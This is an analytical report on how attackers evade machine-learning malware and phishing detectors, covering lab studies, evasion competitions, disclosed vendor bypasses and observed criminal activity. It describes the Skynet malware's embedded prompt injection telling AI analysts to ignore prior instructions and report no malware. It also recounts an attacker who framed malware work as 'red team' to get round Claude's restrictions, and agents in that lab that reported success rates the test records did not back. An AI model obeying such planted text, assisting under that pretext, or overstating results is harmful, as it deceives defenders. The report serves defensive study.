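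When the researchers retested the disguised files on later versions of seven products, the average evasion rate had fallen by only about seven percentage points after seven months. But they kept the experiment isolated, so the vendors probably never received the altered files. If a criminal used such files against customers, the vendors would have a chance to analyse them, and the files could stop working much sooner.

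All these results concern static scanning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a sandbox, a cloud service or runtime monitoring could still catch the files. They also limited the study to files whose detection depended on a small number of bytes, which may favour simpler detection methods.

### Was a learned model involved?

When a verdict depends on fewer than twenty bytes, the product is most likely using a signature or a hand-written rule. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found static checks provided most of the detection in commercial antivirus products. They also copied the predicted regions into harmless programs, and nine of the eleven products then raised false alarms. A model that used evidence from the whole file would be less likely to flag a harmless program because of one small fragment.

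This evidence is strong but not conclusive. If a model scores a file just above the detection threshold, changing a few bytes can push the score below it. A model can also learn to rely on a short sequence that happened to be common in its malicious training examples. And a product may keep its best models in the cloud, where a test of its local scanner won't reach them.

A file that evades a product by breaking a signature match is not an adversarial sample, even if it came from a tool built to attack models. The success of random changes in the MEME experiments also suggests that some evasions do not depend on fooling a model. Rigaki and Garcia suggest that deployed products sometimes contain simple rules that such changes can bypass.

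The tests in *MAB-Malware* are more informative because the tool removes every unnecessary change after evading a detector, and the researchers examine the changes that remain. If changing a single byte is enough, the attack has probably broken an exact match with known malware. If the file evades detection only after the tool adds a lot of content from harmless programs, the detector is more likely to be using a statistical model, though there are other possible explanations.

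In *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023), more than 80% of MAB-Malware's successful samples transferred between research classifiers, but at most 7% transferred between those classifiers and commercial products. This suggests that the products did not rely mainly on similar models. They may have used very different models, or combined a similar model with signatures that still caught the samples.

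A vendor needs to know which component failed, because retraining a model will not fix a fragile signature. The distinction also matters to anyone who cites these tests as proof that attackers can fool AI-enabled defences. The tests show that some products' static scanners are easy to evade, but they usually can't show that a learned model made the mistake. A vendor could find out by recording which layer gave each verdict. Microsoft's account of the fake Flash update shows that at least one vendor keeps such records, but outside researchers rarely see them.

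### Repeated tries against an endpoint product

Endpoint products combine antivirus scanning with other defences. Outflank, which makes tools for professional attack simulations, reported in 2025 that it had built a small language model whose output got past Microsoft's endpoint product about 8% of the time. The work took about three months and cost about $1,500.

This figure is lower than the 59% and 84% from the antivirus tests, but it is in some ways more worrying because the target was a more complete product. The rates also have different denominators, since Outflank counted the share of the model's output that got through, while the antivirus researchers started with files that the product had already caught.

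An attacker can try more than once. If each try has an 8% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 12 tries is 1 − 0.92¹², or about 63%. With 28 tries it reaches 90%.

Assuming that the outputs succeed or fail independently probably overstates the chance that at least one succeeds. Outputs from the same model may resemble each other, and a product that recognises their shared features may block them all. In the extreme case, where all twelve succeed or fail together, the chance of a success stays at 8%.

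The calculation matters most if the attacker can test in private. Someone with a copy of the product can discard the failures and use only the output that worked, as criminals did in a testing laboratory that Sophos found. The victim then sees only one attempt, with no earlier failures to serve as a warning. But a copy connected to the vendor's cloud service may report the failures to the vendor, and disconnecting it removes some of the defences that the victim's product will have.

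On the victim's own network, each failure may raise an alert. If the defenders stopped the intruder after any failure, the intruder would get only one try, with an 8% chance of success. If they respond to only half of the failures, and the intruder keeps trying until one side wins, the chance of success is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.5), or about 15%. If they respond to one failure in ten, it rises to 47%. An organisation that ignores most of its alerts therefore gives a weak attack many of the advantages of private testing.

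These rates go out of date quickly, and the change sometimes favours the defender, as the stronger results of the newer EMBER classifier show. In August 2026, researchers published tests of language-model agents against commercial EDR products. The antivirus experiments had not included this kind of attacker. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, had already reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that AI systems were rapidly getting better at carrying out cyber tasks on their own.

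## Competitions and disclosed bypasses

Security companies ran the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) every year from 2019 to 2022. Entrants altered malicious files or web pages to get them past machine-learning models. The competition is useful evidence because many people attacked the same targets under the same rules. The organisers also checked that altered files still worked before awarding points, which most laboratory experiments on malware did not do.

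### Fifty files and three models

Endgame, the company behind the EMBER dataset, started the contest in August 2019 with two partners. According to the first-round announcement, Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, entrants received fifty malicious Windows programs and three models. Two were MalConv and the EMBER trees, the usual targets of laboratory research. The third was a version of MalConv without negative weights, so signs that a file was harmless could not offset signs that it was malicious.

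Entrants had full access to the models. They earned a point for each model a file got past, up to a maximum of 150. The organisers ran every altered file in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does, and the file had to leave the same traces as the original.

Elastic warned that none of the models was fit for production. The organisers had set the thresholds so that the models caught all fifty original files, and at those settings both versions of MalConv flagged more than half of all harmless files.

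Microsoft sponsored the 2020 round with CUJO AI, a network-security company, and other partners. Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) announced a contest for defenders as well as attackers. Defenders submitted their own detectors, which had to flag fewer than 1% of harmless files, miss fewer than 10% of malicious ones and answer within five seconds. Attackers could query these detectors but not inspect them. If two attackers tied, the one with fewer queries won.

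| Round | Models | Maximum score | Best score | Winner's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, malware | 3 | 150 | 150 (at least two teams) | Not counted |
| 2020, malware | 3 | 150 | 150 | 741 |
| 2021, malware | 6 | 300 | 196 | 600 |
| 2021, phishing | 7 | 70 | 70 (four teams) | 320 |

SECRET, a group at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, won the attackers' track of the malware rounds in 2020 and 2021. In 2019 it reached the maximum score but came second because another entrant had reached it first.

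### Old tricks against new models

*Shallow Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2019) describes how SECRET looked for weaknesses by hand in the first round. They added random data to the files, then text from harmless programs, and counted how many files got past each model. Large amounts of this text weakened all three models, even the one without negative weights. Copying header fields from harmless programs got only six files past all three.

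The method that worked on every file was to hide the malware inside a new, ordinary-looking program that extracted and started it. The team padded this program with data from harmless files. The team had full access to the two neural networks and could have computed gradients for them, but didn't need to.

In 2020, padding alone earned SECRET 44 of the 150 points, none against the strongest detector. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2020) explain in *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* how they got the rest. Hiding the malware inside a wrapper program defeated the EMBER decision trees. Making the wrapper resemble a harmless program supplied with Windows defeated the team's own detector, and encoding the hidden malware defeated the third detector. Encoding is a standard classical evasion technique, but the team chose it in response to the detectors' verdicts, so the results count as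 adversarial samples.

Ceschin and colleagues report an average of fewer than five queries per sample. That average is for evading one model, and the average for each of the fifty malicious programs was about 15. The figure also leaves out a lot of preparation. One of the three detectors was the team's own and another was public. According to SECRET (2020), the team had also connected its own sandbox to the contest's models to check that altered files still worked.

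CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) includes a small experiment comparing the winning method with two others. One of the organisers uploaded ten of the original files to VirusTotal, where 79% of the engines flagged them on average. The winner's versions lowered the average to 62%. Adding sections of meaningless data lowered it to 65%, and putting the malware in a self-extracting archive made with ordinary archiving software lowered it to 53%. The archives evaded more engines than the winning entry without any study of a model, although ten files are a small sample.

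In the same round, a fault in the functionality check led to the wrong winner being announced. CUJO AI first declared Ryan Reeves the winner because he had used fewer queries than SECRET. While reading his description of the method, the organiser realised that for the last five days the system had accepted every altered file as working, even if it crashed. After the correction, SECRET still had 150 points and took first place, while the author of the blog Embrace The Red came second with 47. Sandbox problems also disrupted the check in other years, forcing the organisers to reset the scoreboard many times in 2019 and to validate some files by hand in 2021.

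For 2021, the organisers banned wrappers that carried the original malware as a payload. They argued that a real antivirus product would catch the malware once the wrapper wrote it to disk, and SECRET (2021) accepted the argument. The winning attacks of the first two rounds might therefore have failed against a complete product.

SECRET redesigned its wrapper to run the malware in memory, but some of the fifty programs could not run that way. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) notes that for the first time nobody achieved a perfect score. In SECRET's provisional table, the second-placed entrant scored 167 with 3,004 queries and the third scored 114 with 55,701, so sending more queries did not make up for knowing less about what to try.

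### Detectors that flagged almost everything

Only two teams submitted valid detectors in 2020, and the organisers added the EMBER trees as a third. One of the two submissions, PEberus, came from a group at the Technical University of Braunschweig. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes how it combined several kinds of model with a stateful defence, which takes earlier submissions into account. PEberus won because it resisted the attackers better than the other two detectors, but SECRET still got all fifty programs past it.

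SECRET's detector came second. Afterwards, the team retrained it on 594 adversarial samples from the 2019 contest. The retrained detector caught all of the team's new adversarial files, none of which the original had caught. But retraining also raised the false-positive rate on ordinary Windows programs from 0.1% to 78.54%, so the detector was catching malware mainly by flagging most files.

For 2021, the team removed features that attackers could easily change and retrained on only the fifty adversarial samples from 2020. In the team's own test, the new model missed 0.31% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 2.57% of the harmless ones. The malicious files included the fifty training samples.

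This model won the defenders' track. CUJO AI reports that fewer than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions evaded the best detectors. Many submissions probably came from attackers who were still experimenting, and more failed attempts would have lowered the percentage further. SECRET reports 162 evasions of its model, or 4.18% of the 3,874 across all six detectors. Neither percentage measures how likely a skilled attacker was to get a given file through.

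Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company that also competed, tested the contest's detectors on ordinary programs and found that SECRET's detector flagged most of them. SECRET admits that its model treats almost everything outside a fresh Windows installation as malicious. The model had met the limit of 1% false positives because the organisers' harmless test files were not varied enough. No company could use such a detector, and its first place is little guide to building a robust one.

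### Phishing pages

Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) added a phishing track, partly to attract people who could edit a web page but not a compiled program. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), attackers had to alter ten artificial phishing pages to evade seven models that read the pages' source code. Each altered page had to look identical to the original in an automated browser. Attackers saw the models' scores and earned a point whenever a model's estimated probability of phishing fell below 0.1.

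Four of the nine entrants earned all 70 points. The winners, from Kaspersky, did so with 320 queries. The organisers' own testers had needed about 5,000, even with some inside knowledge. Another entrant sent 110,222 queries and scored 3 points.

Kaspersky's team considered training a surrogate model, but a rival had already reached the maximum score with 343 queries, and submitting all ten pages to all seven models took 70 queries. The team instead submitted a few test pages and guessed what the models were reacting to. Its solution hid the encoded phishing page among ordinary prose, and the browser rebuilt the phishing page on loading.

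The models were stricter than any practical filter could be. Four of the seven gave harmless pages, such as Wikipedia's, scores well above 0.1. But the models used only the page's source, and Kaspersky points out that real products do not rely on this alone.

According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022), the organisers responded by dropping the malware track and training some of the phishing models on the page as the browser assembles it, which defeated the previous year's encoding trick. splint, the second-placed entrant, gives the new maximum score in *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition* as 80 points, for ten pages and eight models. The organisers no longer counted queries, but the winner was not the entrant who sent the most.

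*Evading Anti-Phishing Models*, by Gao, Ampel and Samtani, who took part that year, describes the contest as a real-world setting. That overstates its realism, because the organisers had trained the models for the contest and entrants did not have to get past any other defences.

### Cylance and the video game

Disclosed bypasses are closer to the real world, since they concern products that customers were using. On 18 July 2019, the Australian company Skylight Cyber announced a "universal bypass" of CylancePROTECT, an AI-based endpoint product owned by BlackBerry. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight had analysed the product's engine and model. They found that the model relied heavily on text inside a file and counted text from a particular video game strongly towards the file being safe. When they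 added this text to malware, it outweighed the signs that the file was malicious.

Skylight reported that its bypass worked with all ten of the top malware programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* gives the same figures. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, put the reported rate at about 85% and noted that the rate in Cylance's internal tests was only 50%. It considered the difference unimportant in practice because, at either rate, an attacker would need little effort and would not have to rewrite the malware.

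BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the problem and promised an automatic fix within days. On 21 July it disputed the word "universal", saying the bypass defeated one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. By then it had corrected the scoring in its cloud service and planned to update customers' computers in the next few days. BlackBerry explained that the product extracts features from a file before an algorithm scores them, and that the technique manipulated those features.

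A method that fails on at least one file in ten is not strictly universal, so BlackBerry's objection was reasonable. But customers had good reason to worry if the same added text could get half of all malware past the main static check. The published rates do not measure how often other components would have stopped the malware once it ran.

Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised Skylight for publishing the bypass without telling Cylance first. Cylance therefore had to develop its fix when attackers could already read about the weakness.

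### Proofpoint's visible scores

Proofpoint's e-mail filter wrote details of its spam scoring into message headers, the technical lines that accompany an e-mail. Anyone who collected enough scored messages could train a surrogate model on them. An attacker could then use the surrogate to learn which e-mails would receive favourable scores, according to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in a public register of software flaws. Positive Technologies' *PT-2020-10610 · Proofpoint · Proofpoint Email Protection* (2020) credits the finding to Nick Landers and one other researcher.

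The researchers needed the filter's scores but not its code. An outsider could get the scores if a customer's mail system returned messages sent to non-existent addresses and left the headers attached.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that the flaw affected all versions of the product but disputes its severity. It says the score in the headers was an intermediate one that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the engine behind the score was not used to detect malware. It adds that Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that the vast majority of customers also used a newer engine, which adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient.

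Proofpoint rated the severity 3.7 out of 10, or low. Positive Technologies lists a rating of 4.3, or medium, under an older version of the same rating system.

Proofpoint recommended that customers reject messages to unknown recipients before they could bounce, and let customers leave the scores out of the headers. Both measures cut off the attacker's information without changing the model. Vendors can do this much faster than they can make a model robust, but it doesn't stop attackers from using surrogates they have already trained.

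The register entry for this case refers to "preferable scores" and gives no evasion rate. A better spam score does not necessarily get a malicious e-mail delivered.

### Kaspersky's attack on its own model

In June 2021, Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, published an attack by the company's machine-learning team on one of its own malware-detection models. MITRE ATLAS includes it as a case study. The product computed a file's features on the user's computer and sent them to a model in the cloud. The team worked without access to the model's internals but knew which features the product used. It trained a surrogate model and used the surrogate's gradients to alter malicious files, most of which then evaded the real model. Kaspersky was both attacker and vendor, so nobody disputed the claim in public, but the result rests on the company's own tests.

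Kaspersky also entered the malware track of the 2021 contest and began with the same techniques. The team trained a neural network on EMBER data and used its gradients to alter files. The altered files also fooled models with completely different designs that the team had trained on the same data. But five of the six contest detectors still caught them, and the sixth was so poor that almost any change to a file could fool it.

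The team then studied which features mattered to the detectors and made the malware resemble a harmless Windows file. The altered files would have earned about 180 points, enough for second place, if nobody had checked that they worked. But some failed in the contest's sandbox, and the team finished sixth. Sixth place had 86 points in SECRET's provisional table.

The two attempts suggest that knowing which features a detector measures made a large difference. Kaspersky's researchers knew the features their own product used but had to guess those used by the contest's detectors. Their successful local tests gave them false confidence because all their practice models were trained on the same data.

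### Vendors as attackers

A vendor can use the same methods to look for weaknesses before anyone else does. CrowdStrike, which makes endpoint products, generates adversarial samples and trains its own classifiers on them. CrowdStrike says this makes the classifiers more effective, but an outsider would need the classifier from before and after the training to check. Endgame gave a similar reason for sponsoring the first MLSEC, hoping that defenders who knew how attackers could alter a working file would prepare their models for some of those changes.

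SECRET's experience shows why any such claim needs to include a false-positive rate. After retraining in 2020, the team could truthfully have reported that its detection rate for the new adversarial files had risen from 0% to 100%. A vendor should do better than a university team because it can query its own model without limit, test it on far more harmless files, and repeat the attack after each round of training.

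### How much a module could take over

Skylight could read Cylance's model, Proofpoint's headers exposed a score, and Kaspersky's staff knew their product's features. In all three cases, the attackers were specialists who had studied one target closely. SECRET saw only labels in the 2021 contest, but it had competed twice before and knew the inner workings of one of the six detectors. CUJO AI likewise attributes part of the leading attackers' success to what they learned from building their own detectors.

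A ready-made module can easily reproduce what such people find. Once Skylight had identified the favoured text, a few lines of code could have added it to any program, and the result would have been much like an ordinary exploit module. CERT/CC expected that unsophisticated attackers could use the flaw. SECRET automated its 2020 wrapper and put it on a website where users could upload files. A year later, the team had to redesign it because of new rules and a wider mix of file types.

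Finding a bypass with a module is much harder. During the 2020 contest, the SECRET team tried to add harmless features to compiled malware with an existing software library. The library had worked in simple tests but broke every malicious file, so the team had to write a new program. Kaspersky's gradient method was closer to what a general-purpose module offers, and it failed against five of the six detectors.

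The 2021 organisers offered a bonus prize for a competitive attack that Counterfit could automate, and Kevin Yin won it. A tool could therefore reproduce at least one competitive attack, though Yin did not finish in the top two. Automating a method that a person has already devised is easier than having the tool find one. These contests took place before language-model agents could carry out long technical tasks, so they do not show whether software could now do more of the work of studying the target.

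### Failures that nobody publishes

According to the organisers, about 60 people registered for the 2020 contest, and five got a working file past at least one model. Some of the others may never have tried. Without these figures, someone who read the winning team's paper, which reports a perfect score, might assume that the detectors were easy for anyone to beat.

Nobody counts the failed attempts to bypass commercial products. A researcher who spends three months on an antivirus model and finds nothing has no flaw to register and little to present at a conference. Many teams may have given up for each one that succeeded, as Skylight did, or very few. The Cylance and Proofpoint cases therefore can't show what share of products a similar effort would bypass.

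Successful bypasses also go unpublished. Criminals have good reason to keep them secret, and professional testers often owe their clients confidentiality. It is unclear whether more failures or successes go unpublished, so the number of published bypasses is a poor guide to how vulnerable products are.

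## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Researchers bypassed Cylance's antivirus product and exploited Proofpoint's spam scores, but they did not attack either company's customers. A case counts as exploitation only if an attacker used an altered input against a victim who had not agreed to a test. The attacker must also have altered the input to evade a learned detector, using either the detector's verdicts or a rough knowledge of what it measures. Finally, there must be evidence that the alteration helped, ideally that the same detector catches the input without it.

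Few investigations can establish that an attacker designed malware to fool a model. A company that finds malware on its network has the final file, but normally none of the versions the attacker tried first. Even if the file got past an AI-based detector, the company can't assume the attacker designed it to do so, because detectors also miss plenty of ordinary malware.

### Phishing pages near the threshold

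The best-known search for such attacks is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). It followed a research seminar that July, where people from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess".

When presenting their paper in February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial samples or gradient calculations. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, since a company that lets in disguised malware will probably report a break-in rather than an AI failure.

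They then asked a well-known security company for data from a phishing detector that it was using. The detector relied on deep learning to judge what a page looked like. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, explain how a detector of this kind works at a large security company they call Sigma. It compares a screenshot of the page with the genuine websites of known brands. If the page is one of those genuine sites, the detector accepts it. Otherwise, neural networks estimate how closely it resembles each brand, and the highest estimate decides what happens:

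- If the resemblance is high, the detector treats the page as phishing.
- If it is low, the detector treats the page as harmless, because it may belong to a company the detector doesn't know.
- If it falls in between, the page goes into a queue for a human analyst, and the company uses these difficult cases to improve the detector.

In July 2022, the detector that Apruzzese's group studied was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, which is an ordinary weakness of trained models that an attacker can exploit without any effort. From the rest, the researchers picked a small set of pages that seemed evasive and published screenshots of 100 of them on the website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

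MITRE ATLAS includes the study as a case. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial database that reproduces the entry, lists how often each change occurred:

| What the phishers had done | Count |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company name | 16 |
| Left out the visual logo | 13 |
| Used a different visual logo | 12 |
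| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Used several forms or images | 10 |
| Added a background pattern | 8 |
| Obscured the login | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several changes. None of the changes requires access to the model or its scores. Someone who guessed that a scanner compares logos could think of most of them in an afternoon. Apruzzese and colleagues note that such techniques have been known for decades.

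Some of the changes may not be deliberate. A blurred or stretched logo could come from a phisher who copied a small image carelessly. A background pattern is harder to explain that way, but the screenshots don't show what the phisher intended.

It is also unclear how much the changes helped. According to PromptRiskDB, the pages evaded the model that compares appearances, but other components of the company's system identified them. Sigma's pages, which date from late 2022, seem to have been more successful. Draganovic and colleagues write that the pages they studied had not met the stricter threshold, so users had seen them.

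The sample is limited in what it can show about gradients because a page joined the queue only if the detector was uncertain about it. If an attacker had calculated a change that pushed the estimate into the low range, the detector would have accepted the page as harmless and no analyst would have looked at it. The sample therefore leaves out the most successful attacks, whether calculated or guessed. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" on their last slide about whether real attackers compute gradients.

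### The person behind the detector

A phishing page that gets past a detector still has to persuade someone to type in a password. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested this with 470 people, who each judged fifteen screenshots. All of them saw genuine pages. Half also saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw adversarial ones, including pages from the set of 100.

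Participants spotted the phishers' evasive pages more easily than the ordinary phishing pages. An attacker may gain little from blurring a logo to get a page past the software if the blur makes the victim suspicious. However, the ordinary pages came from a different collection, so the evasive ones may have been cruder from the start. The researchers also altered phishing pages themselves to fool a detector they had trained. Of the four types of change they made, only added typing errors clearly made the pages easier for people to recognise as phishing.

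The participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more careful than usual. Draganovic and colleagues didn't tell their 126 participants the topic. Some of Sigma's pages deceived almost all of them, including people who worked in IT, while most participants easily recognised other pages. A few criminals therefore produced pages that got past a deployed model and would also have fooled most people, though the study doesn't show how the criminals made them.

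### A larger collection of pages

The 100 pages came from one company in one month. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven image-based detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages that imitated 270 brands. These pages came from addresses reported to an industry group between July 2021 and July 2023. The researchers examined 6,000 of the failures by hand.

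Many of the evasive pages were simple. Some had no logo, so a logo-based detector had nothing to compare. Others had a logo in a different colour or lacked the login form that a detector checked for. One fake Facebook page showed the name in capital letters and a different font.

Ji and colleagues describe these as ways attackers evade detectors, but the seven detectors were research models, so the phishers had little reason to test their pages against them. A page without a logo may just have been made quickly. The failures are better evidence that the models are fragile than that criminals were targeting them. One model caught 78% of the phishing pages but also flagged 93% of the genuine ones, so no company could have used it.

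The researchers also calculated tiny changes to logos that would mislead the models, and found that logos altered to mislead one model could also mislead another. These samples, which the researchers made themselves, show that calculated attacks on such detectors are possible, but phishers may not need them if leaving out the logo works.

*Visual obfuscation*, an entry in the security company Push Security's catalogue of phishing techniques, describes phishing kits, which are ready-made software for running fake login pages. The kits let criminals vary the layout, colours, background and logo of each page. According to the entry, this is meant to defeat scanners that use a computer-vision model to compare a screenshot with known login pages.

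A phishing kit is probably the closest criminal equivalent of a framework module, because one person builds the disguise and many others can use it. But the variation resembles the random code in Metasploit's first evasion module. The entry doesn't describe a kit that submits pages to a detector and uses the verdicts to improve them. It also gives no evasion rate, so it is hard to tell how much the variation helps.

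### Guessing and calculating

An attacker can produce an adversarial sample by trial and error, without computing a gradient, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). Other attackers may guess which change will help, without seeing any response from the detector.

Repeatedly testing samples against a product that reports to its vendor leaves the vendor with a series of related files. An attacker who uses a surrogate model can do all the calculation on their own computer, so the vendor may see only the finished sample. Blind guessing leaves just as little evidence, which is one reason it is difficult to tell from a single file what the attacker did.

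Attackers often find both testing and calculation difficult against deployed systems. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, in which the first layers are meant to stop attacks that rely on many attempts. Every layer combines machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and doesn't come immediately, so a spammer who later loses an account can't easily work out which message caused it or how a model scored that message.

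*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about machine-learning detectors of network intrusions. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients, and the systems aren't built to answer their queries. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are therefore blind changes, which require neither gradients nor query responses. The paper also repeats the observation by Apruzzese's group that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. It cites the group's work for this and doesn't report a new search, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

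The gap between research and practice was wide when Apruzzese's group examined it. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, the group classed 88 as adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. A study of a neural network in isolation may be sound, but it doesn't show how a spammer could get past the layers in front of the network.

### Skynet's message to AI analysts

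Language models that analyse malware are open to a different kind of attack, prompt injection, which anyone who can write a sentence can attempt. In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal a malicious program that its author had named Skynet. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the program contained instructions in plain English for any AI model that might examine the code to ignore its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware.

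The attack was aimed at a kind of system already in use. Malware analysts had begun to connect language models to their reverse-engineering tools so that the models could read a program's code and explain what it did. Some of these models could also run commands on the analyst's computer, so a successful prompt injection could do more damage than a wrong verdict.

Check Point Research gave the sample to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, after making sure the models couldn't do any harm. Both ignored the passage and continued the analysis. The test covered only two models from spring 2025, so it doesn't show that every AI-based scanner would have resisted. But the researchers thought the passage was badly written and had probably never been close to working.

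The rest of the program also looked unfinished. It set up resources that it never used. It collected private files from the computer but printed them on the screen instead of sending them to an attacker. Check Point Research considered calling it an isolated component or a proof of concept, and could only speculate about why the author had included the message.

Skynet gives unusually clear evidence of intent, since the message's only purpose is to influence an AI model. It fails the other parts of the test because Check Point Research identifies no victim and the message changed neither model's verdict. The author does not seem to have relied on the message, because the program also checked for signs of a virtual machine, a familiar form of classical evasion.

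Check Point Research expects more and better attempts at prompt injection as security products make greater use of language models. It compares this to the introduction of sandboxes, which led malware authors to develop hundreds of ways to evade them. The comparison is reasonable, and a prompt injection takes far less work to add to a program than most sandbox checks. Because the presence of a prompt injection shows only that an attacker tried, anyone assessing a later case should ask whether it changed the verdict of a security tool in actual use.

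### A criminal testing laboratory

An attacker's mistake gave the clearest view of how criminals prepare files. Analysts at the security company Sophos noticed an unfamiliar computer under a customer's account that was setting off alerts for files in a test folder. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes the tools they found when they investigated, which were for developing malware and testing it against endpoint products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft.

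The attacker had set up one virtual machine with Sophos's product, another with CrowdStrike's and a third with no endpoint product. The third machine let the attacker check whether a program worked with no product to block it. Many of the academic experiments on malware detectors lacked this check.

AI agents did much of the routine work. One, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set the rules for the others, and another tested programs against the products. The attacker also instructed agents to read articles by security researchers, reproduce the techniques in the laboratory and report the results. Sophos thinks the attacker probably called the project a "red team" framework to get round Claude's restrictions on writing malware.

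People remained in charge of the attempts to bypass the products, which Sophos describes as a structured cycle of engineering and testing, with human review. AI mainly helped to coordinate the work and support experiments.

The laboratory produced nearly 80 modules, which tested more than 70 techniques. The agents first reported that most attempts failed. After several rounds of changes, they reported that almost every module got past the products. Sophos warns that the recorded test results don't necessarily support this claim, and it could not explain the difference. The case therefore doesn't establish a reliable success rate, even one as low as Outflank's 8%.

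Sophos linked this attacker's work to known ransomware and data-theft operations, so the attacker had victims, at least indirectly, but Sophos doesn't trace any particular intrusion to a file from the laboratory. The attacker also tested against whole products, so each verdict could have come from a signature, a behavioural rule or a trained model. Sophos doesn't describe the attacker using a surrogate model or calculating how a detector would respond.

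The laboratory provides strong evidence that criminals use trial and error against endpoint products, but very little that they attack the AI models in those products.

Sophos (2026) stated in its July announcement of its AI security report that "the tools and techniques were familiar", but that attackers developed and tested them much faster. This fits the laboratory results well. An attacker who can try more variations in a week doesn't need a new kind of attack, and the vendor has less time to respond to each variation.

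Sophos's wider casework suggests that such discoveries are uncommon. In the year to 29 June 2026, staff monitoring customers' networks tagged 86 cases as involving AI. Sophos reviewed them and confirmed only 34 as malicious activity involving AI. It then added four cases from other investigations, including the testing laboratory. The category is much broader than adversarial samples, since another of the four was a fake Claude website that installed malware.

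### Incidents and exercises in ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS includes both real attacks and demonstrations, so readers have to judge each entry separately. Three entries show how much they differ.

Kaspersky's attack on its own malware model was an authorised exercise in which no customer lost anything, so it is evidence of what a skilled team with inside knowledge could do.

MITRE reports that criminals defrauded a foreign tax authority of over $77 million through what it calls an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system. This counts as an incident because there was a victim and a learned system made the wrong decision. But MITRE's summary doesn't explain how the criminals produced their input. They could have used a convincing image of another person or altered an image to exploit a quirk in the model, and "adversarial" could describe either method. The system also checked identities, so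 the case is weak evidence about attacks on malware detectors.

The phishing study lies between the two. Criminals made the pages and put them online, so the phishing was real, but researchers chose which pages to call adversarial and inferred the phishers' methods from screenshots.

Even a careful count of incidents and exercises would not show how often each occurs. The tax case is in ATLAS because somebody submitted it. A researcher who carries out an attack knows about it and usually wants to publish, but a company that has been deceived may not know, and has good reasons to keep quiet if it does. The catalogue could therefore grow quickly because more researchers were testing AI systems, even if crime had not changed.

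### Successes that nobody sees

If a detector accepts a malicious file and nothing else raises an alarm, the defender has no record of an attack. The number of known cases therefore depends on how often investigators discover and explain attacks, as well as on how many attacks occur.

Nobody has good enough figures to tell whether a small number of public cases reflects few attacks or many. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals got 1,000 adversarial samples past detectors in a year. If victims discovered half of the intrusions, investigators worked out how the attacker had made the file in one of every fifty of those, and companies published a fifth of the findings, the public would hear of two cases. The public would also hear of two if only ten samples had got through, investigators had explained all ten, and companies had published a fifth of the findings.

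In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues show that employees can catch some of the attacks that security software misses. They studied phishing messages that had passed every security layer at five companies. The companies knew about the messages only because suspicious employees reported them, over a period of ten months. The collection would therefore leave out the most successful messages, which deceived both the software and the recipient.

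The study also shows that successful evasion doesn't imply an attack on a model. The researchers had to build their own analysis system to overcome cloaking, in which a site shows a harmless page to security scanners and the real phishing page to victims. Cloaking is a classical evasion technique that keeps the phishing page from reaching the detector, so it would work just as well against hand-written rules as against a learned model.

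The lack of reports is more informative about some attacks than others. An attacker who submits hundreds of versions of one program to a product connected to the vendor's cloud should leave a conspicuous trail, and vendors have commercial reasons to look for such trails and publish what they find. If criminals did this often, more cases like the Sophos laboratory would probably be known. This reasoning is much weaker for an attacker who trains a surrogate in private or keeps a product offline while testing against it, because the vendor might then receive only a single file that looks like any other new malware.

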